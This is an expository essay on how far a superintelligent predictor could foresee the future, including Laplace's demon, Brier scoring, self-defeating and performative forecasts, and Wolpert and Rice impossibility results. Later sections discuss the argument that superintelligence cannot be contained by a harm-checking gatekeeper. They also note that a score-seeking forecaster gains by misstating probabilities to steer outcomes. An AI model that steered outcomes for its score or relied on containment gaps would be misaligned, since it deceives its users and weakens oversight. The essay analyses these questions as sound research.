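# How far a superintelligent agent could predict the future, and how much prediction is enough

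## The question, its origin and the terms it needs

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every piece of matter at a single moment. If it could also carry out the calculation, he wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, "nothing would be uncertain" for it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon, though he never used the word "demon", and it is still the standard picture of perfect foresight. Laplace had first expressed the idea in 1773, and Maupertuis, Boscovich, Condorcet and d'Holbach had all published versions of it before him. He used it to explain why people need a theory of probability, since he thought the human mind would always remain infinitely removed from such an intellect.

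Laplace granted his intellect exact data, exact laws, unlimited computation and a place outside the world it was predicting. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, which limits any predictor that has to measure that state. Critics often raise this objection against Laplace, but it doesn't apply to his intellect, which knows every position and velocity without error.

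If the laws of nature are exact, meaning that they allow only one future for each present, the world is deterministic. Predictability depends on what a particular predictor can find out and work out, so a deterministic world could still surprise everyone who lives in it. Physicists disagree about whether our world is deterministic. Under the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics it is not, while the many-worlds and de Broglie–Bohm interpretations keep the underlying dynamics deterministic. Under all three, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents an observer from learning a particle's exact position and momentum at the same time.

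Computation is also limited. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the whole universe, treated as one computer, could have performed about 10<sup>120</sup> elementary operations since it began. A machine on one planet could perform far fewer. Laplace's intellect observes the world from outside without disturbing it, whereas a predictor made of matter is part of the world it predicts and can affect it. Such a predictor is called an *embedded predictor*.

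A *superintelligence* is an agent that far exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks but still has to obey physics and logic. It has none of Laplace's four privileges in full. The question is how far it could predict the future without them.

### The dispute over relevant outcomes

The modern form of the question no longer requires total foresight. A clear example is an argument from about January 2025 under Will Petillo's post "What if Alignment is Not Enough?" on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Petillo asked whether alignment, meaning that a system's goals match the interests of the people it serves, would keep people safe even if somebody achieved it. His post was based on substrate needs convergence, the thesis that self-sustaining machine systems will evolve to make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, whatever their initial goals. *Substrate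 Needs Convergence* concludes in its introduction that the only way to be safe from such systems is not to build them.

Dakara, a forum user who debated the post with WillPetillo in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*, almost certainly wrote the objection that matters here. The objection is that a superintelligence does not have to predict 100% of the future to leave people better off. It would be like a guardian angel who misses some dangers, but fewer than people would miss on their own. For example, a bioterrorist who got past the superintelligence's defences would have got past human defences more easily.

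The answer appears to come from Forrest Landry. Its writer keeps the longer version on a website that also carries Landry's essays, one of which comes up in *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a discussion of his arguments. Landry, if he wrote it, agreed that nobody needs to predict everything or predict perfectly, and that it is enough to predict "some relevant things reasonably well in a reasonable time-frame". But he rejected the conclusion, claiming that no superintelligence could predict a broad class of those things. His example was whether the machine's own existence, together with everything needed to sustain it, will cause the near-total extinction of humanity over the next few hundred years.

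Neither Landry nor Petillo believes that any mind can predict everything, so a proof that none can would not settle their disagreement. A long list of things that a superintelligence could predict very well would not refute Landry either, unless it included the outcomes he has in mind. Their disagreement is about *relevant outcomes*, meaning outcomes whose occurrence changes whether an agent meets a stated goal. Petillo was willing to grant that an AI helper could control where a chair stands in a room, and thought the more significant difference lay in the context. The fate of a species over centuries differs greatly from the position of a chair, and in several ways.

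### What a prediction can get right or wrong

An engineer in a town behind a flood wall might want to know the height of the river at the gauge, the number of houses that will flood, or only whether water will come over the wall. The last is often the easiest to predict. How precise that forecast must be depends on how close the river will come to the top of the wall. An error of half a metre doesn't matter if the river will peak two metres below the top, but it can make the forecast wrong if the river will peak ten centimetres below.

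The *prediction horizon* of a quantity is how far ahead forecasts of it still beat its long-run average. With rain already in the hills, the engineer can say a good deal about tonight, but for one particular night next year she can only quote the long-run frequency of floods at that season. Reliability is a separate matter, because a method may give good answers six days ahead on most occasions and fail badly on a few, and those few may be the floods. Even a perfect forecast must also arrive in time for people to act on it, which here means before the only road out floods.

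These requirements trade off against one another. Describing a system by a few averages or categories instead of its full detail, known as *coarse-graining*, can extend the prediction horizon. Anyone can predict that London will be warmer next July than in January, but nobody can say today whether it will rain there on a given July afternoon. Whether the lost detail matters depends on the goal. A farmer choosing a crop may not need to know which afternoons will be wet, but someone planning an outdoor wedding will.

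Landry's "reasonable time-frame" could mean how far ahead a prediction reaches or how long it takes to produce. A limit on one need not be a limit on the other, and both matter. A forecast of tomorrow's weather that isn't finished until next week is useless, however accurate it is. Landry's example of extinction over a few hundred years concerns how far ahead the prediction reaches, while the remark in the same comment about predictions that take infinitely long concerns the time needed to produce them.

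How much an agent needs to predict also depends on whether it can act. An engineer who can open a sluice gate when the water rises needs to foresee less than one who can only watch. But acting on a forecast can make it false. If the town hears that forty people will drown tonight and everyone leaves, nobody drowns. The engineer should have said that forty people would drown if nobody left. Most predictions that help an agent choose what to do are conditional in this way, with one for each action it might take, and the agent can test only the prediction for the action it chooses.

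Prediction is *sufficient* when it is good enough for the best available policy to keep the chance of missing a stated goal below a stated limit. How good it must be therefore depends on the goal, the limit and the available policies.

### Probabilities and how to score them

A *point prediction* states exactly what will happen without attaching a probability, such as that the river will top the wall on Tuesday. A *probabilistic forecast* gives a probability for each possible outcome, such as 30% that the river tops the wall and 70% that it does not. If the river stays below the wall, the point prediction was wrong, but the 30% forecast was neither right nor wrong. Judging the forecaster takes a record of many forecasts.

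One thing to look for in the record is *calibration*, the property that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other figure the forecaster uses. Another is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For events that either happen or do not, write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, with *o* = 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score over *N* forecasts is the average squared error:

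Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the errors on both outcomes and so comes out twice as large, which is a trap for anyone comparing scores from different publications.)

Now consider a forecaster who says 10% every time, about events that happen 10% of the time. Her calibration is perfect. When the event happens she incurs a penalty of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and when it does not she incurs (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Her expected score is

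0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09

which looks excellent beside the 0.25 of the person who always says 50%. Yet she cannot tell one case from another. She gives the same number on the day before the flood as on the driest day of the year.

A colleague with some knowledge of the subject sorts 1,000 such cases into two groups. He gives the event a 40% chance in 200 of them, and it happens in 80. He gives it a 2.5% chance in the other 800, and it happens in 20. He too is perfectly calibrated, and his score is 0.0675. His score is better only because he can tell likely cases from unlikely ones, which statisticians call *resolution*. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of foresight, and a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how common the events were.

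Rare disasters make this worse. If an event happens once in a thousand cases, a forecaster who always says 0.1% has an expected score of 0.000999, and one who always says "never" has an expected score of 0.001. The scores differ by only 0.000001, although the second forecaster would never take a precaution and the first might. For an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction, there is no record to score, so any trust in the forecaster has to come from her answers to other questions and the reasons she gives.

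The algebra of the score holds one more lesson. Let *c* be the true chance of the event given everything that anyone could know beforehand, and let the forecaster state *p*. Her expected score is

*c*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *c*)*p*² = (*p* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*)

She can bring (*p* − *c*)² to zero by stating the true chance, but no one controls *c*(1 − *c*). With *c* = 0.1, the second term equals 0.09, which is exactly the score of the woman who always says 10%. If a better instrument would separate the cases that look alike to her, she is doing badly, but if nothing in the world separates them in advance, a superintelligence would also score 0.09.

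### Why predictions fail

A forecast can fail because the predictor lacks information, because it lacks the computation to use the information it has, or because nothing yet settles the answer. These failures look the same when forecasts are scored, but greater intelligence could help with some far more than others. The 2025 dispute is largely about this difference. Dakara treats the blind spots of a superintelligence as a smaller version of human ignorance, which shrinks as intelligence grows. Landry insists that some of them will never shrink: "It is not a question of intelligence, it is a result of logic." A record of human forecasting failures supports neither position until someone shows what caused the failures.

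*Missing information* is the ordinary case, as when a player does not know what a face-down card is. A more intelligent agent can infer more from the same evidence. It also knows what to look for next and can build the instrument to find it. But it cannot use information that never reached it. Sensors detect only part of the world and add noise, and some facts leave no trace that anyone could collect in time. For example, an attacker who works alone and tells nobody the plan leaves little evidence for even a very good detective.

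*Missing computation* is less familiar, because people seldom have all the facts and still find themselves stuck. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the result, that number completely determines the primes, so a reader lacks no information. But if the primes are well chosen, no publicly known method would let today's computers recover them within a lifetime. More intelligence can make the largest difference here, through faster machines and above all through better methods. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without following every rock on the Moon, because somebody found a short calculation that gives the same answer as the long one. Some problems may have no such shortcut, and then a predictor has to go through as many steps as the process it is predicting, however intelligent it is.

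*Indeterminacy in the world* would remain even with all the facts and unlimited computing. On the Copenhagen interpretation, nothing about a radioactive atom today settles when it will decay. If the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation is right, something does settle it, but no measurement can reveal enough of it to improve the forecast. A superintelligence could work out the correct probability of decay but could not improve on it. That probability may be enough. An engineer designing a reactor's shield needs the rate of decay across trillions of atoms, which is very steady, and does not need to know when any one of them will decay.

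*Indeterminacy in the question* is easy to mistake for a lack of foresight. The question "Will people be better off in 2100?" has no answer until someone specifies which people and in what respect, so the most an intelligent predictor can do is ask for a more precise question. In other cases the question is precise, but giving the answer affects the outcome. Suppose a man has decided to do the opposite of whatever the predictor tells him, and can always do so. The predictor cannot correctly tell him whether he will go left or right, although an observer who kept quiet might know which way he would go.

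## Logical arguments about a predictor inside the world it predicts

A simple machine, called a *counterpredictive device*, can replace the man who does the opposite of whatever the predictor tells him. It has a lamp and a slot for a card. At noon the predictor must insert a card marked 1 to predict that the lamp will be on a minute later, or a card marked 0 to predict that it will be off. The machine reads the card and sets the lamp to the opposite state.

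*P* is the number on the card and *A* is the state of the lamp. The wiring makes *A* = 1 − *P*, and a correct forecast needs *P* = *A*, so *P* would have to equal 1 − *P*. The only solution is ½, which is on neither card. Nothing in the machine is random, and anyone who knows the wiring can tell from the card what the lamp will do. Greater intelligence doesn't help the predictor, even if it knows the wiring too, because either card it chooses will be wrong.

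Letting the card give a probability *p* that the lamp will be on doesn't solve the predictor's problem either. Suppose the lamp goes on if *p* is less than 50% and stays off otherwise. If *p* is 50% or more, the Brier penalty is *p*², which is at least 0.25. If *p* is lower, the penalty is (1 − *p*)², which is more than 0.25. The lowest possible penalty is therefore 0.25, which anyone could get by always saying 50%, without knowing anything about the lamp.

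Yet the predictor completely controls this machine. If it wants the lamp on, it inserts a 0. It can correctly predict what would follow from each card, and its only limit is that it cannot correctly announce which outcome will happen.

### What the paradox requires

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine cannot fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, divide his case into three arguments. In two of them, he argues that a physical predictor lacks the capacity to describe its own act of describing or to hold enough information about itself. The third uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer whether it will be able to answer, at some later time, a question about the consistency of the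 information it then holds. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that prints an error message whenever it meets such a question, which would make its response easy to predict.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a person who wants above all to falsify a prediction of her choice and does not need to be shown it. She knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that she would go left, she would discover this and go right. So the information either implies something false or implies no particular choice. Scriven wrote that "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," and he thought this problem went deeper than the familiar trouble with published forecasts, which can be avoided by keeping the forecast secret.

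Scriven used an experiment on himself to argue that a person can defy even a predictor who knows everything about him. Somebody guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. An omniscient predictor would also have to choose left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching its prediction. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that an omniscient predictor would have made.

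Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied in 1966 that Scriven's argument had a hidden premise, that the predictor and the chooser could both finish their calculations. The chooser has to reproduce the predictor's calculation, and the predictor has to work through the chooser's, which includes that reproduction, so how much computing each needs depends on how much the other does. For any given chooser there could be a predictor with enough computing to predict her. For any given predictor there could also be a chooser with enough to defeat it, but it doesn't follow that one chooser could defeat every possible predictor, which is what Scriven needed to show.

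People who cannot reproduce a superintelligence's calculations cannot use them to defy its forecasts, as long as it keeps those forecasts private. But acting on a forecast may reveal it. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent reads a driver's record and refuses him collision cover. The driver can infer the agent's forecast from the refusal, and he may then drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. Scriven advised a predictor with good secret information to save it until using it would bring a very large gain, because the information may work only once.

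The lamp needs almost no computing, because it only has to read a card. Rummens and Cuypers kept this form of the paradox, in which the device receives the forecast and the predictor must commit to it by a set time. Without that deadline, an extremely fast predictor could wait until the device had no time left to react, though a forecast made that late would hardly be a prediction.

They also explained how this can happen in a deterministic world. Let *U*₀ be the complete state of the world at the start. The laws of nature then determine both the prediction, *P* = *g*(*U*₀), and the action, *A* = *h*(*U*₀). An observer outside the world can make its own forecast, *P*\*, and set *P*\* = *A*. These three equations in three unknowns always have a solution, because *P*\* isn't an event in the world and affects nothing there. A predictor inside the world must also satisfy *P* = *A*, but the laws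 have already determined *P*. That gives three equations in only two unknowns, which may have no solution. If the predictor gives up and inserts a 0 by default, the outside observer can foresee both the 0 and the lit lamp. Laplace's intellect escapes the paradox because he placed it outside the world.

Rummens and Cuypers count an embedded predictor as successful only if it can predict every future event, so it fails if there is a single lamp it can't predict. They suspect that the problem is widespread, since gravity and electromagnetism connect any predictor to everything else. But they accept that someone calculating Jupiter's orbit can ignore the calculation's effect on the planet. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and denies that the paradox has any bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. That is correct if "predictable" means predictable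 from outside, but not if it includes forecasts that the system receives before it acts.

### Wolpert's inference devices

A forecast can fail even if nobody reads it. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves this using only the fact that the predictor belongs to the world it predicts, without assuming a lamp or person that does the opposite of what is forecast.

Let *U* be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on *U*. The setup function *X* gives the device's configuration in each history, including its program, its data and the yes-or-no question it must answer. The conclusion function *Y* gives the answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. The definition doesn't limit the device's speed or memory.

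Now let Γ be any quantity with at least two possible values, such as tomorrow's weather. The device *infers* Γ if, for each value γ, it has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history where it has that setup. Here is a device in a world with only four possible histories:

| History | Question in the setup | Weather | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will it rain? | Rain | Yes |
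| 2 | Will it rain? | Dry | No |
| 3 | Will it be dry? | Rain | No |
| 4 | Will it be dry? | Dry | Yes |

This device infers the weather perfectly, but it cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no. In symbols, a correct answer would require *Y* = −*Y*, which is impossible when *Y* is +1 or −1. The same reasoning applies to any device, so each has at least one yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, and Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem is closely related.

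Wolpert turned the question about a computer's own answer into a question about the future of a deterministic universe. Suppose a computer will display a yes or no answer on Monday. Let *H* be the set of Friday states that the laws of physics produce from every possible Monday state in which the display reads yes. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside *H* on Friday. If the display reads yes, the universe is in one of those Monday states and will be inside *H* on Friday, and if it reads no, the universe will be outside, so the answer is wrong either way. Giving the computer years to run or loading the correct answer into its memory would not help.

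Wolpert called two devices distinguishable if no setup of one rules out any setup of the other. He also proved that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other. Suppose they could. Device 1 would have a setup for the question "Is device 2's answer yes?", which guarantees *Y*₁ = *Y*₂. Device 2 would have a setup for "Is device 1's answer no?", which guarantees *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history *Y*₁ = *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁, which is impossible.

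One of the two devices may still infer the other. *Strong inference* is a more demanding relation, in which one device can bring about any setup of the other and correctly give the resulting answer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the theorem that no two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not distinguishable. So two superintelligences could not each fully emulate the other. But the theorems concern guaranteed correctness, and both could still be right about each other most of the time.

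The diagonal proof shows that for each device there is at least one question it can't answer correctly. It doesn't show how many such questions there are or whether anybody would care about them. The exact states of the whole universe that make up the set *H* need have nothing in common except that the display read yes on Monday, so there is no reason to expect *H* to match an outcome such as a flood or a war. Wolpert also proved that for any single quantity there is some possible device that infers it, and he wrote that although the limits are unavoidable, "often they are not relevant".

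Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list his theorems among many that they consider important for AI, and conclude that impossibility results based on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. A promise to answer every question correctly would fail, but a promise about one relevant outcome fails because of these theorems only if that outcome is among the questions the predictor cannot answer correctly. Landry's claim that logic prevents a superintelligence from foreseeing human extinction would need a separate argument that extinction is one of them.

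### Forecasts that come true when people hear them

Every card's prediction is wrong because the lamp's response jumps from one extreme to the other, but many things people forecast respond gradually to the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in the same year, used this gradual response to show that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it.

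Suppose a radio station forecasts the share *p* of commuters who will use a bridge, and the share who then use it is *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.8*p*, because a high forecast puts people off. If the station forecasts 90%, only 18% come, and if it forecasts 18%, 75.6% come. But a forecast of 50% is a *fixed point*, meaning that it comes true when announced, because *p* = 0.5 solves the equation *p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p*.

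If the actual share responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast matches the share that results from it. When the forecast is 0, the actual share cannot be lower, and when the forecast is 1, the actual share cannot be higher. The actual share minus the forecast is therefore zero or more at the first extreme and zero or less at the second. Because this difference changes without jumps, it must equal zero for some forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

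Scriven doubted that elections always meet the condition. Suppose 54% of voters support a candidate, but 6% of all voters will desert her if a poll forecasts that she will win. She gets 48% if the pollster forecasts a win and 54% otherwise, so no announced figure is right. If only 3% would desert her, the pollster could correctly announce 51%. Markets can have a similar problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

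Even if a fixed point exists, the forecaster still has to find it. The radio station could forecast each day the share that came the day before. If it started at 90%, its next forecasts would be 18%, 75.6%, 29.5%, 66.4% and so on, with the distance from 50% shrinking by a fifth each time. If commuters reacted more sharply near the fixed point, so that each extra percentage point in the forecast kept away more than one per cent of them, the forecasts would move away from 50%.

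Companies do something similar when they retrain a machine-learning model on fresh data that the model's own predictions have changed. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions *performative* if they influence the outcomes they predict. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has helped to produce leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges to such a model. A 2023 survey with the same main title describes later convergence proofs for several models retraining at once and for generative models that learn from their own output. The generative models converge only if the amount of earlier models' output in the training data is small enough.

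A stable forecast can still be a bad one. Suppose that a published forecast of a 50% chance that a bank will fail makes depositors so nervous that it does fail half the time. A forecast of 0% calms them, and the bank survives. A forecast of 100% starts a run that destroys it. All three forecasts are calibrated, but the Brier score is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0 for each of the others. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes stable predictors from *performatively optimal* ones, which have the lowest error on the data they bring about. The 0% and 100% forecasts are both performatively optimal, so a predictor that cares only about its score has no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

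It may not have a reason to state the true chance either. A *proper scoring rule*, such as the Brier score, rewards a forecaster for stating what she believes, provided that her statement doesn't affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* concerns forecasts that do affect it. Suppose an event has probability 0.1 + 0.8*p* after a forecast of *p*. The only fixed point is 50%, and it has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster announces 100%, the true chance becomes 90%, so the forecast is false. Yet its expected score is

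0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10

The forecaster does better by misstating the chance, because the misstatement makes the world easier to predict.

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson propose a remedy for a question-answering AI system. Training adjusts each forecast as though the forecast did not affect the outcome's probability, which removes the reward for pushing the world towards an outcome that is easier to predict. In the example, this would lead the system to forecast 50%. It would not determine which of several fixed points a system in the bank's position should announce.

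### Calibration when no single forecast is right

A forecaster can still have a good long-run record when outcomes jump in response to the forecasts. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that an efficient method can always find calibrated forecasts, however abruptly outcomes respond to them, provided that the outcomes lie in a bounded range and the forecasts affect only the outcomes, not the background facts about each case. The earlier fixed-point proofs showed that calibrated forecasts existed but gave no efficient way to find them.

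The solution is to choose forecasts partly at random. In the example of the lamp that reads probabilities, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 49% and 50%. The lamp always goes on after 49% and always stays off after 50%, so over many days it is on about half the time, close to the average forecast of 49.5%. The forecasts show almost no error on a test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly equally, though an examiner who checked the 49% forecasts separately would find every one badly wrong. Perdomo's guarantee likewise holds relative to a chosen collection of tests. He also proved that forecasts can pass very demanding collections of tests while explaining none of the variation in the outcomes, so this kind of calibration doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the lamp will be on tonight.

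In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) built a predictor with a similar property for mathematical statements, including statements about the predictor itself. Their algorithm gives each statement a probability and revises it each day as a theorem prover produces proofs. They treat the probabilities as market prices, which the algorithm sets so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

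The logical version of the lamp is a series of statements, one for each day, each of which is true exactly when the algorithm gives it less than a 50% chance on that day. If the prices stayed well below 50%, the statements would all be true and a trader could profit by buying them. If the prices stayed well above 50%, the statements would all be false and a trader could profit by selling them. The prices therefore converge on 50%. A trader who reacted to the tiniest difference from 50% could still make money, but traders can't do this because their orders must vary continuously with the price.

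An ordinary computer program can therefore give sensible probabilities to questions about itself without contradiction. However, the probabilities are guaranteed to become good only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It ends up assigning 50% to the self-defeating statements, which avoids the paradox but doesn't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

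### Two agents predicting each other

Unlike the lamp, opponents in a conflict often have a reason to defy a forecast, because each gains by knowing what the other will do next. In the game of matching pennies, players A and B simultaneously turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match and loses a dollar to B if they don't. If both know the payoffs, the only equilibrium is for each to choose at random with equal probability. Neither can then foresee the other's next move, but each can correctly predict the probabilities, so rationality and prediction don't conflict.

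Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, changed what the players know. In their example the winner receives an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which coins came up, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. They play every day and see each other's past moves. Foster and Young ask whether the players can learn to predict each other's probabilities.

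Suppose the record so far leads B to forecast a 0.127 probability that A will play heads. B will choose at random only if heads and tails then give her exactly the same expected satisfaction. Her tastes could have taken any value in a continuous range, while only finitely many forecasts were possible at this point in the game. An exact tie therefore has probability zero, so she will choose one side for certain. If A predicts well, he will expect her choice and match it. But if B also predicts well, she will expect this and switch. So if both players choose rationally, they cannot both predict accurately.

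This version of the argument assumes that the players ignore future rounds. Foster and Young extended it to players who care about them, and their proof covers any way of learning from the opponent's observed moves. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of the player's forecasts goes to zero over time. In a broad class of games like matching pennies, if the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, at least one player never learns to predict, with probability one. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* states in its published abstract that predictions go substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". A manuscript version makes the stronger claim that somebody predicts badly in almost every period.

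The theorem assumes that players act on any difference in payoff, however small, and learn about each other only from past moves. It does not cover a superintelligence that could read its opponent's preferences or program directly. It also does not cover players whose initial beliefs give some positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy, because the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players do learn to predict. John Nachbar argued that such beliefs are hard to find in games like this one. An onlooker may also predict better than the players, because under some simple learning rules the long-run frequencies of heads and tails settle at the equilibrium even though the players keep predicting each other badly.

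An agent that knows an opponent's exact probabilities may still be unable to defend itself well. Scriven imagined an attacker choosing at random between two cities and a defender with enough missiles to protect only one of them properly. If the defender guesses the right city, it has a 75% chance of handling the attack, so its overall chance is 50% × 75% = 37.5%. If the attacker chooses among five cities instead, the defender's chance falls to 20% × 75% = 15%. Greater intelligence would not improve its guess, but enough missiles to protect all five cities would raise its chance to 75%.

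## Computability theorems and what they say about particular programs

A computer program either eventually stops or runs for ever. The *halting problem* is to write a checker, a program that can always determine in finitely many steps whether any given program would stop on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such checker can exist, and Alonzo Church independently reached the same conclusion. A type of question is *undecidable* if no single program gives the right answer in every case.

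The proof is much like the example of the lamp that does the opposite of what the card predicts. If someone had written the checker, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the answer is "stops", Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about at least this case.

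Contrary defeats only the checker it contains, and no program defeats every checker. For any single program with a fixed input, one checker could always print "stops" and another could always print "runs for ever". One of them is right, although we may not know which. Undecidability only appears when one checker has to cover infinitely many cases.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result beyond whether a program stops. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on which output, if any, the program gives for each input, and not on how the program is written or how long it takes. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't.

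To see why, let Z be such a property, and suppose that a program that never stops lacks it. (If such a program has Z, the same argument works for the property of lacking Z.) Let G be a program that has Z. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I, discards the result, and then does whatever G does. If T stops, the new program behaves exactly like G, so it has Z. If T runs forever, the new program does too, so it lacks Z. A checker for Z would therefore solve the halting problem.

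More intelligence wouldn't help a machine that has to obey physics. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that, under known physics, no machine can compute anything that Turing's simple model of a computer cannot. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster, but it can't solve the halting problem.

### A program that does harm only if another program stops

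Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to AI safety, and a journal published their article in 2021. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that takes a program R and its input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world, and correctly answers whether running R on D will harm humans. A second function would then let R run if and only if it is harmless. To show that nobody can write the first function, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I and does two things:

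1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world, so that this step harms nobody.
2. If T stops, it runs a routine that harms humans.

HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T stops on I. Anyone who could compute Harm could therefore apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops on I, for any T and I. That is impossible, so Harm cannot be computed.

The proof is correct, but it holds for programs of any intelligence, in any language that can express every computation and contains a harmful instruction, including spreadsheet languages. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any other program. But a program that can run any other program is still a particular program rather than an arbitrary one, and much of the later disagreement is about this distinction.

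The paper's definition of containment is also demanding. A strategy must stop the machine from acting when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. A human inspector who found a routine for harming people in HaltHarm would refuse to run it without checking whether T stops. That would be safe, but it would fail the definition whenever T runs forever, because HaltHarm would never reach the harmful routine and the inspector would have blocked a harmless program. So the theorem rules out a gatekeeper who blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A gatekeeper who rejects every program that lacks a proof of harmlessness never lets a harmful one through, provided that the proofs are sound, but also rejects harmless programs that lack a proof.

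Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people might be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox replies that the theorem covers only semantic properties and that intelligence probably isn't one, because it depends partly on speed. He suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, even with the same answers. He makes a similar point about morality, using the example of a program that has less than a second to choose between three dangerous paths for a bus carrying twenty schoolchildren. He argues that the program hasn't acted morally if it finds the best path an hour later.

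This removes one argument for undecidability but doesn't show that these properties are decidable. Fox gives an example of a non-semantic property that is still undecidable, having exactly *n* internal states and stopping on every input. He also accepts that harmlessness is undecidable if, as in Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, it depends only on a program's outputs.

### Approximate and time-limited prediction

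In the 2025 exchange, a writer who appears to be Landry made a stronger claim than Alfonseca and colleagues. He claimed as a purely mathematical result that no program can predict, even approximately, whether an arbitrary program has some abstract property, in the general case and in a relevant time. He argued that this theorem applies to alignment because alignment is a property of a program, and that an artificial general intelligence counts as the general case because nobody can predict what it will learn.

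Turing and Rice proved nothing this strong. Whether the claim is true depends on what "approximately" and "in a relevant time" mean:

| Task, for every program and input | Can one program do it? |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the program ever stops | No |
| Give an upper limit, however generous, on the running time of any program that stops | No |
| Decide whether it stops within *n* steps | Yes, but sometimes only in about *n* steps |
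| Decide whether it ever stops, if its memory is limited and it receives no further input | Yes, but the cost can be enormous |
| Answer "stops", "runs for ever" or "don't know", and never answer wrongly | Yes |
| Be right about a share of programs that approaches 100% as they get longer | In some programming languages |

Landry's claim is strongest for estimates of running time. If an estimator could give, for every program, an upper limit on how long it might run before stopping, a checker could run each program up to its limit and conclude that any program still running would never stop. That would solve the halting problem, so no estimator can give such limits for every program, however loose they are.

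Halting becomes decidable when there is a deadline, because a checker can run a program for *n* steps to see whether it stops within them. The same method settles whether a program with a known input will carry out a specified instruction within *n* steps. Landry's extinction example covers only a few hundred years. A processor that performs a billion steps a second gets through about 10<sup>19</sup> steps in 300 years. That number is finite, so undecidability does not prevent predicting what the processor will do in those years, given its program and all its future inputs. The obstacles are that nobody has all those inputs and that running through the steps takes time.

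No method avoids that much computation in every case. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program stops within *n* steps while using fewer than *n*/2 steps. A version of Contrary could run the checker on its own code, get the answer with steps to spare, and then do the opposite, so the checker would be wrong. For some programs, then, the checker needs about as many steps as the program is allowed. Faster hardware still helps, because the limit applies to the number of steps and not to how long each step takes.

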